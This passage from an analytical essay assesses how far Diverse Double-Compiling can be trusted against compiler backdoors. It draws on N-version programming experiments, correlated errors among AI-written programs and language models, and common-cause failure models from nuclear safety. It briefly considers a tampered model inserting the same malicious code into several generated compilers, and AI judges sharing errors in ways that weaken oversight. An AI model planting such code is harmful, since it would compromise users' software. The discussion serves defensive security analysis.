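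The compiler relies on GCC's tools when it runs, which is a much bigger problem. In February 2026 its own assembler and linker were still somewhat buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. It also called GCC itself for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 machines. If a tester used the compiler in this form to check GCC, a corrupt assembler could add the back door to stage1, however independent the 100,000 lines of Rust were. The tester would have to use an unrelated assembler and linker, and would also need to know how the Rust compiler was built.

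DDC can tolerate two of the compiler's other faults. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that the compiler handled correct C well but was very bad at rejecting incorrect C. Its output is also slower than what GCC produces with optimisation turned off. The tester would still have to find out whether the compiler can translate a particular sP, since none of the programs on Carlini's list is a C compiler.

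Jones also found that at least one optimisation did nothing, even though the source code appeared to perform it. This is harmless in itself, but it suggests that something deliberately hidden in 100,000 lines of generated code would be hard to find by review. A tester could instead ask a model for a smaller compiler that supports only the parts of C that sP uses.

The main benefit of easily produced compilers is that the tester can choose one late. A tester could have a model write a new compiler after the suspect compiler's release, and the attacker could not have corrupted it beforehand. The advice to prefer older compilers serves the same purpose, because an old compiler dates from before the attacker had a target. A new compiler is worse only if the attacker can interfere while the tester is making it, which is quite possible if the model runs on a computer full of software that the suspect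 compiler built.

Five compilers written by one model might not provide five independent checks. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, discusses a project that produced five programs in five languages from one 23,000-line specification, and concludes that the question of correctness has moved from the code to the specification. The five compilers would also share the model. Somebody who had tampered with it might get the same malicious code into all of them, although that code would be visible in the source.

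### Old processors for inspecting warheads

Arms-control researchers have applied the argument from age to hardware. To verify that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads, inspectors could measure the radiation from each one, but the measurements would reveal design secrets. Researchers have therefore proposed an information barrier, a machine that measures the radiation and shows only whether the warhead passes. The inspectors have to trust this machine, but a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light", as Alexander Glaser explains in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

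After nearly thirty years of research, nobody had produced a widely accepted machine for inspecting nuclear weapons, partly because it is hard to show that modern electronics contain no hidden switches. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, proposed using the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and arcade games. Its designers had no idea anybody would use it to inspect weapons, so they had no reason to add a hidden switch for that purpose. It also has only about 4,200 transistors, which makes it far easier to examine than a modern chip.

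Kütt and Glaser built a prototype from an Apple IIe computer and a standard radiation detector. It detected subtle differences in radiation in two or three minutes, using a chi-squared test to check whether two sets of counts differed by more than chance would explain.

This shows that an old processor is fast enough for the job, but trusting it still depends on where the particular chip came from, because the host country could put a new chip in an old case. The inspectors might buy a large number of 6502s from unrelated sellers and pick one at random, as a tester might pick a compiler. The prototype also contained new software and a custom board to process the detector's data. Kütt and Glaser published the board's design, so people can inspect it, but they can't argue that the board was made before anyone thought of inspecting warheads.

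### Scoring a candidate

A candidate must first be able to compile sP, with any necessary patches. The tester can then give it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the following questions, with 0 for an unknown answer.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it share code with the suspect compiler? | A lot | A little | None that anyone can find |
| Did the suspect compiler or its relatives help to build it? | Yes | Only through tools such as the assembler | No, and records support this |
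| Is this copy older than the suspect compiler? | No | Yes, according to one source | Yes, according to several independent copies or old hashes |
| Does it run in a different environment? | Same system and processor | Partly different | Different processor, system, libraries and assembler |
| Has the tester altered sP? | No | Renamed or reordered parts | Rewrote it in another language |
| Did different people make and distribute it? | No | Different developers, same distributor | Different throughout |
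| Could the attacker have predicted the choice? | Easily | It was one of a few | It was one of many, or new |

By this method, icc in Wheeler's GCC test scores well on separate code and separate people. It gets 0 for age, environment and altered source code, and 0 for build history because that is unknown. Anthropic's compiler has the same strengths, and would get 1 for build history if the tester used GCC's assembler and could document the rest.

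The tester shouldn't add up the points, because an attacker needs only one route. A corrupt operating system can still defeat a compiler that scores 2 on six questions and 0 for environment. The tester should find the zeros and work out which would be easiest to improve. For icc, the tester could use an automatic tool to rename the variables in GCC's source code in an afternoon, but finding out how Intel built its compiler in 2008 might be impossible.

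## Measuring how often separately made components fail together

Two compilers can score well for diversity and still fail together more often than the tester expects. Nobody has measured this for corrupt compilers, but researchers have measured it for ordinary programming mistakes since the 1980s because of a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's answer. The technique works best if the versions fail independently, because two programs that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 would then fail together on only 1 in a million.

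Engineers had also proposed a verification test that relies on this assumption. They would write two versions, run both on many inputs, and accept the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. This avoids having to work out the right answers, but, like DDC, the test wrongly passes if both versions contain the same fault.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to check simulated radar data against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and use the results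 to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

The students agreed not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, because a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs, which they thought was equivalent to about 20 years of real use. For each input, a version had to produce 241 true-or-false values, and it failed if any of them was wrong. They checked the values against a 28th program, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. The gold program was an unproven trusted component. But if it alone had made a mistake, all 27 versions would have appeared to fail on the same input, and no more than eight ever did.

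Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or about 1%. If p1, p2 and so on are the versions' separate failure rates, and they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is:

P0 = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − p27)

P1 = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + p2/(1 − p2) + ... + p27/(1 − p27)]

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P0 − P1

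P0 is the chance that no version fails, and P1 is the chance that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) works this out as 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The total was about 100 standard deviations above the total expected if the components failed independently (z = 100.51). A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

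The failures of some pairs of programs were much more closely linked than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from California, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two had failed independently, we would expect 0.3 shared failures. Version 20 had less than a 0.1% chance of failing on a random input, so someone who used that rate to predict how often it would fail where version 8 did would have guessed about 1,000 times too low. A DDC tester who uses the 0.2% figure for m instead of the 5% makes the same kind of error.

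Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four other programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers, though it makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Knight and Leveson thought the programmers had misunderstood the geometry and the arithmetic. They didn't blame the specification, which they had already revised after another group's experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

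### The dispute over the experiment

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of its inventors, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main criticism was that the students had worked too casually and a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis and Lyu cited their own UCLA study of six versions, in which they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that Avizienis and Lyu had counted faults instead of joint failures, so they hadn't tested independence. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of two programs,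 had caused failures on the same inputs. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers little room to differ.

Their best evidence was a later experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The programmers used methods close to those of the UCLA study, and Kelly himself was in the group that analysed the results. That group, led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A better process might still produce independent failures, but the critics had no data showing this.

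Joseph made a different objection, which is more relevant to DDC. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most versions make the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every joint failure. They replied that a system that gives no answer when it needs to has also failed. This is true of a system that controls an aircraft, but a DDC tester who gets two different wrong files sees a mismatch and investigates, so the test passes wrongly only when the errors match.

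The distinction seems to have made little difference in this experiment. Recounting the votes separately for each of the 241 values gave the same results. Since each value could only be true or false, versions that failed together must usually have given the same wrong value somewhere in their output.

Knight and Leveson studied one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and claimed less than many people remember. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. On average, a system of three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single version, so voting made the programs about 17 times as reliable. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have made them about 600 times as reliable. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some systems of three were less reliable than some single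 versions.

### How hard inputs make separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together. They considered all the programs that people might write for a job, and defined the difficulty θ(x) of each input x as the proportion of those programs that fail on it.

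For a given input, two programs chosen at random fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Taking the average over all the inputs that occur in use gives:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step follows from the definition of variance, which is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that no program fails on the others. An average program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.01² = 0.0001 of inputs. But they fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 of inputs, which is ten times as often. The difference, 0.0009, is the variance of θ.

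When the first program fails, we learn that the input is hard, so the second program's chance of failing is 10% instead of 1%. The programmers copied nothing from each other, but the hard input is a common cause of both failures.

The more difficulty varies between inputs, the more often separately written programs fail together. If every program had a 1% chance of failing on every input (θ = 0.01), failures would be independent. Eckhardt and Lee thought such uniform difficulty was unlikely in practice. In one hypothetical case, programs failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal was a voting system that failed on fewer than 1 in a billion. Five versions would have been enough if failures were independent, but the variation in difficulty raised the number to 17. On an input that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

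The formula is more useful for explaining joint failures than for predicting them. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ for a new program would require many programs written for the same job, which real projects don't have. People therefore have to measure the dependence between the actual programs instead of deducing it from how separately the teams worked.

### When the methods differ on purpose

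Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same process. Littlewood and Miller removed this assumption in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, perhaps with a different programming language or different kinds of testing, each method has its own difficulty function. The formula becomes:

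P(both fail) = mean of θA × mean of θB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, components made by the two methods fail together less often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent. This can't happen in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because it has a variance in place of the covariance, and a variance can't be negative.

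In the earlier example, suppose each method finds 10% of inputs hard, but not necessarily the same 10%:

| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Inputs on which both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 0.001 | 10 times as many |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 5 times as many |
| 1% | 0.0001 | The same |
| None | 0 | None |

Each program fails on 1% of inputs in all four rows, so a tester who examined the programs one at a time couldn't tell which row applied.

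Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived and don't think anyone could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. But using different methods should still reduce joint failures as long as the methods are about equally good, which supports choosing a trusted compiler unlike the one under test. If the second method is much less reliable, its extra failures can outweigh the benefit of using different methods.

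### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and researchers have begun to measure whether these versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and test programs. They attempted 69 programs using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

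Of those 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of that 115 comes from one program that failed on 10,469 inputs and would often have failed alongside others by chance, which makes the excess look smaller than in 1986. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

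The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

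Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is still useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But the one poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and any two better programs can outvote it. Voting did much less to reduce failures from the shared mistake. Eighteen programs had between 100 and 1,000 failures. At least two of these 18 are in 31% of the possible groups of three, so if all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, the groups would average 131 failures. The shared mistake can therefore account for nearly all the failures that remained.

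A wider study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this wasn't peculiar to one specification. It covered 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. If one program fails F1 of T tests and another independently fails F2, the expected number of shared failures is F1 × F2 / T. The programs shared far more than that. Voting among five programs raised the proportion of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected under independence. When the programs all came from the same model, that share was below 30%.

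Changing the model helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions. This is another reason not to count five compilers from one model as five independent checks.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Joint failure misleads a comparison only if the wrong results match, which is easy to measure with multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

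Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend using a different measure. Some of this agreement may be due to mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question will appear to share an error. Such mistakes would affect the most accurate models most, but they are unlikely to explain all the agreement, because models with a common design also agreed more.

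One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Perhaps one model was derived from the other, or both came from a common source. When a tester doesn't know how two products were built, they may be nearly the same even if they come from separate companies, and measuring their errors can reveal this.

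Kim and colleagues also had one model mark another's answers, which made the marker the trusted component. The marker overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

Using a marker from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures the correlation between the errors of models that judge which of two answers is better, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The average was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for models in Google's Gemini family. Six leading models provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five less capable models raised this to 3.8, because they made different mistakes.

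A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

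Measuring models in pairs can also underestimate how often a larger group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%, one-thirtieth of that rate. An average over pairs can obscure a few questions that every model gets wrong, much as an average failure rate obscures variation in difficulty.

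### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

Wheeler argues in his dissertation that Knight and Leveson's experiment doesn't undermine DDC. N-version programs have to work for a wide range of inputs, while the trusted compiler only has to translate sP correctly. DDC is also meant to detect a deliberate, self-perpetuating attack, and doesn't have to show that a compiler is free of mistakes.

The first argument is only partly right. If the input is fixed, its difficulty can't vary, so in Eckhardt and Lee's model the chance that two compilers both mistranslate sP is θ(sP)². But the tester doesn't know θ(sP). If one compiler mistranslates sP, that suggests sP is hard to translate, so the tester should think the other compiler is more likely to mistranslate it too.

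Even so, shared accidental mistakes are a small threat to DDC, because two wrong outputs are much less likely to match exactly when they are large files than when they are true-or-false values or multiple-choice answers. A mistake that did go undetected would be very unlikely to act as a back door.

Wheeler's second argument is stronger. Two programmers may both forget that an angle can be 180 degrees, but they won't both accidentally write code that recognises `login` and adds an extra password. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 1,255 joint failures about how often a corrupt compiler would pass DDC.

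For the same reason, though, a low rate of joint failures wouldn't be reassuring. Researchers could measure every accidental error that two compilers share and still not know m.

Deliberate faults have a different common cause, the attacker. We can adapt the covariance formula by averaging over the situations a tester might be in, with or without an attacker, instead of over inputs. In the running example, if the compilers were compromised independently, both would contain the back door in about 25 cases per million (1% of 0.25%). The tester estimated 500, 20 times as many.

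Unlike a hard input, an attacker can respond to the tester's choice of a second compiler, so the corruption of one compiler can be linked to the corruption of the other even in a single known situation. To measure this link, researchers would need records of past attacks that show how often somebody who corrupted one compiler also corrupted another, and how often the two back doors matched.

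## Combining several passes that may share a weakness

Without records of past attacks, a tester can't measure m, but can try to reduce it by repeating DDC with other trusted compilers, as Wheeler recommends. A corrupt compiler then escapes detection only if it passes every test. The extra tests help less if one event could have defeated them all.

### Multiplying the masking probabilities

Let m(n) be the chance that a corrupt compiler passes n tests. For two tests:

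m(2) = P(first test hides the corruption) × P(second test hides it, given that the first did)

If the second test is no more likely to miss the corruption when the first has missed it, the last term is the second test's own masking probability, and the masking probabilities multiply. Two tests with an m of 5% each have a combined m of 0.25%, and three have a combined m of 0.0125%.

This product rule holds only if the tests are independent when the compiler under test is corrupt, which is when an attacker is involved. Using compilers from separate companies isn't enough to ensure that. If each test has an m of 5%, the chance that both miss the corruption could be anything from 0 to 5%. At 5%, whatever defeats the first test always defeats the second, so the second pass adds nothing.

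### Adding a common cause

The simplest correction allows for one event that defeats every test, such as a corrupt operating system on the machine that runs them all. Call its probability c, given that the compiler under test is corrupt. If the event hasn't happened, each test hides the corruption with probability s, independently of the others. Then:

m(n) = c + (1 − c) × sⁿ

In the running example, let c be 1%. To keep m at 5% for a single test, s must be (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99, or 4.04%.

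Of a million compilers, 10,000 are corrupt. The common cause is present for 100 of these, and they pass every test. Of the other 9,900, 400 pass the first test, 16 of those also pass the second, and probably none passes the third. The number of corrupt compilers still passing is therefore 500 after the first test, 116 after the second, and about 101 after the third.

| Passes | m if tests are independent | Chance of corruption | m with a 1% common cause | Chance of corruption |
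|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1 in 40,000 | 1.16% | 1 in 8,500 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1 in 790,000 | 1.01% | 1 in 9,800 |
| 10 | 0.00000000001% | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1.00% | 1 in 9,900 |

The formula for one pass gives the chances of corruption, using the 1% prior and m(n) in place of m. The calculation keeps the chance that a clean compiler passes at 99.8%, because the slight drop with each extra test is too small to matter here.

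If the tests were independent, every pass would divide the odds of corruption by 20. With the common cause, the second pass divides them by only 4.3, the third by 1.15 and the fourth by less than 1.01. After two passes, the common cause accounts for 100 of the 116 remaining corrupt compilers, so a third test of the same kind would catch few of them. A tester who assumed independence after three passes would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 80, even though the common cause had only a 1% chance of being present.

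### Can DDC be "as rigorous as desired"?

Wheeler's claim that testers can make DDC "as rigorous as desired" would be right if the product rule held. Five tests would then be enough to bring m below one in a million. But if c is 1%, no number of tests will bring m below 1%. With a prior of 10%, a tester needs an m of about 0.09% to get the chance of corruption down to 1 in 10,000. Three independent tests would be more than enough for that, but not even a thousand tests on one corrupt machine would be.

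The claim is therefore true only if the added tests also remove common causes, so that c keeps falling. Wheeler's advice on diversity helps, but some common causes are hard to remove. For example, if one person runs all the tests and reports the results, everyone else depends on that person's honesty and competence, however many machines the person used.

The common-cause formula may itself be too optimistic, because it assumes that s is the same for every attacker. One earlier way of arriving at an m of 5% was to guess that 1 in 10 attackers corrupt other compilers too, and that each of those has a 50% chance of having successfully corrupted the one the tester chose. If that 50% applies separately to each trusted compiler, then:

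m(n) = 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ

This gives 5% for one test, 2.5% for two and 1.25% for three. No single event defeats every test, so m approaches zero as tests are added, but each extra test only halves it. Reaching 0.0125% takes ten tests, instead of the three it would take if they were independent. If the first test misses a corruption, the attacker must be corrupting several compilers, so the second test is more likely to miss it too. Hard inputs have the same effect in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

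### Choosing the next test

Before running another test, the tester should ask what could have made the previous ones pass wrongly, and which of those causes the new test would change. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 1% in the example consists of a 0.4% chance that the operating system is responsible, 0.3% for the download source, 0.2% for the comparison tool and 0.1% for the processor, and that no two of these causes occur together.

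If the second test uses a different operating system, a corruption in the first one no longer defeats both tests. It can still defeat the first test, and the new system might be corrupt too. So c falls to 0.6%, s rises slightly, and each test still has an m of 5% by itself. The formula for two tests becomes:

m(2) = c + (0.05 − c)² / (1 − c)

| What the second test changes, besides the trusted compiler | c | m after two passes | Chance of corruption |
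|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.16% | 1 in 8,500 |
| Processor | 0.9% | 1.07% | 1 in 9,200 |
| Comparison tool | 0.8% | 0.98% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Download source | 0.7% | 0.89% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Operating system | 0.6% | 0.79% | 1 in 12,000 |
| Everything except the processor | 0.1% | 0.34% | 1 in 29,000 |
| All four | 0% | 0.25% | 1 in 40,000 |

Two tests that share only a processor give stronger evidence than any number of tests that share everything, which can't do better than 1 in 9,900. Changing only one thing between tests helps much less, because they still share the other possible causes of error.

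The passes also differ in how much work they take. Comparing the files again with another program on another machine takes minutes, so a tester should probably do it first, but it won't help if the first machine has already replaced stage2 with a copy of the compiler under test. To change the download source, the tester needs copies of the compilers and source code that somebody else has kept separately. A new operating system should start from its own disc and bring its own libraries and shell, or it may still share components with the old one. Changing the processor takes a second physical machine, because an emulator would still run on the first.

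Readers replying to goraxe (2021) in *Bootstrappable builds* named several components that tests with different compilers may still share. One pointed out that a corrupt linker could carry out Thompson's attack as well as a compiler could. JoeBuck answered that GCC's build process can rebuild the linker and assembler too. But he added that builds starting from different compilers still take code from the system's libraries, and that the real threat was now in microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. Somebody who agrees with him would give the processor much more than 0.1% and change it first.

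A third reader suggested using GCC on an AMD64 machine to build a version of GCC for another kind of processor, such as MIPS or ARM, and then using that version to build one for AMD64 again. He thought it would be challenging to write a back door that survived both builds. This is probably true if the payload is made of machine instructions, but a back door that inserts extra source code might survive, because each compiler along the way would translate it for the next processor.

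The next test can use a method other than DDC. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) describes translation validation, which checks for each compilation that the output keeps the meaning of the input. The method doesn't need a second compiler to produce a matching file, so corrupting every compiler likely to be chosen as the trusted one wouldn't defeat it. Its tools could still run on the same operating system and processor as the earlier tests. The paper also mentions proof-carrying code, in which a supplier provides a program with evidence that it is safe in specified ways. This is also useful, but it supports a different claim, since a program can be safe in those ways without matching its source code.

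### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. A plant may have several emergency generators in case one fails, but bad maintenance could disable them all. The beta-factor model divides a component's total failure probability, Q, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the share of failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that such a cause disables every component in the group. If the remaining failures are independent, the chance that all n components fail is approximately:

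βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

In the compiler example, Q is the 5% masking probability and β is 1% / 5%, or 20%. The formula gives 1.16% for two tests and 1.01% for three, the same as before. An engineer who estimates β rather than c asks what fraction of failures a common cause would explain, instead of how likely that cause is.

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced this model with the Multiple Greek Letter model, which allows a cause to affect only some of the components. The earlier model may still be useful when there is little data. For groups of three, the Multiple Greek Letter model adds a second parameter, γ. Here β is the chance that the cause of one component's failure also affects at least one other, and γ is the chance that it then affects the third as well. The common-cause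 probability that all three fail is βγQ.

Some attackers have a 50% chance of corrupting each trusted compiler. If such an attacker has corrupted one, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two is also corrupt. If at least one is, there is a one-in-three chance that both are. So βγQ is 0.75 × 1/3 × 5%, which is again 1.25%.

The NRC can estimate these parameters from experience. Its own models use alpha factors, which come directly from counts of past events:

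αₖ = (failure events that disabled exactly k components) / (all failure events in the group)

Its database contains 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021. A preliminary review found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Until better estimates are available, the handbook tells analysts who have extended the usual common-cause parameters across units to multiply them by 0.1 and to treat the result as a key uncertainty. Separation seems to reduce common-cause failures, but it doesn't eliminate them. Nobody has a comparable database for compilers, so a tester who uses β has to guess its value.

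The handbook's engineering advice may be more useful to a tester than its numbers. It lists four things that can link failures: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. It also warns that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. In 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The pumps had different power sources but a similar part. Similarly, two unrelated compilers may call the same assembler.

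### When a second argument lowers confidence

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two different arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied the claim that a safety system fails at most 1 in 1,000 times that a plant needs it. One argument was that the system had passed many tests, and the other was that it had been formally verified against its specification.

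The trusted component in testing is the oracle, which decides whether each result is right, and in verification it is the specification. In the model, a wrong oracle never reports a failure, and any system passes verification against a wrong specification. If the same misunderstanding makes both the oracle and the specification wrong, the system passes both checks whatever its quality, much as it would under shared subversion.

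The model assumes that the two results are independent once we know the system's true failure rate and whether the oracle and specification are correct. One of its examples has 4,602 tests without a failure and a successful verification, which never makes mistakes if the specification is correct. The remaining chance that the claim is false, which Littlewood and Wright call the doubt, is then:

doubt = (0.368b + 0.00066a) / (0.55 + b + 0.178a)

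Here b is the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, and a is the chance that only the specification is wrong. The other numbers come from assumptions about how reliable such systems usually are.

Suppose the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The doubt is about 0.02% if they are never both wrong, 2.4% if their errors are independent, and 9.8% if they are always wrong together. The doubt therefore varies by a factor of more than 400, even though the evidence and the reliability of each trusted component are the same in all three cases.

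In their examples, two arguments are usually better than one. In one example, each argument alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a substantial improvement, but simply multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%.

In another example, the second argument does harm:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
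| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Passing verification reduces doubt when it is the only evidence, but adding it to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. In this example, the assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct, but believes that even then fewer than 1 in 100 systems would be completely free of faults. A system with any fault almost never passes verification if the specification is correct, but every system passes if it is wrong. Passing is therefore more than 100 times as likely with a wrong specification, and the chance that the specification is wrong rises from 0.04% after the tests alone to 3.7% after the tests and verification. The example also assumes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle is usually wrong too, so the tests lose much of their value.

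Littlewood and Wright say that some of these beliefs may be unrealistic, and they don't say how often real experts would reach such a result. They also couldn't find a case where adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. Philosophers have found similar reversals with varied evidence. For DDC, an extra pass would lower confidence only if, given the earlier results, a corrupt compiler were more likely to pass than a clean one. That is possible if innocent mismatches are common and an attacker who controls the comparison tool makes every test pass.

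### Pairing a tested system with one that may be perfect

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The other is much simpler and doesn't depend on software, so it might be free of design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that this combination is easier to assess than two ordinary systems.

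With two ordinary systems, the chance that both fail depends on the covariance of their difficulty functions, which people rarely know. Now let pA be the chance that system A fails on a random occasion, and pB the chance that system B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one occasion on which it would fail. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The bound pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The multiplication is valid because perfection is a property of B as a whole. Once we know pA and pB, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that A will fail on this occasion.

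In practice, people have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts may be connected. If A fails during testing, for example, an assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, the product bound doesn't solve this part of the problem. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one term, C:

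P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are now the assessor's average estimates, assuming no common fault exists. This is the common-cause formula for two tests with different values of s. It assumes that C accounts for every connection between the assessor's doubts about the two systems.

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, PA is 1 in 1,000 and PB is 1 in 100. The product of PA and PB is also 1 in 100,000, so adding C gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. If PA and PB were both 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would still keep the total above 1 in 100,000. British assessors often impose a claim limit of about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and won't accept a lower failure probability for any system, whatever the evidence. A DDC tester could likewise set a minimum for c and not go below it without specific evidence.

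A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how easily people can miss a common cause. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on the plane. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault prevented it from sending commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the plane's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Treating the faulty computer as healthy had therefore disabled both the pump control and the independent warning. In DDC, if a script on the suspect machine decides which results to report, it could suppress a mismatch in much the same way.

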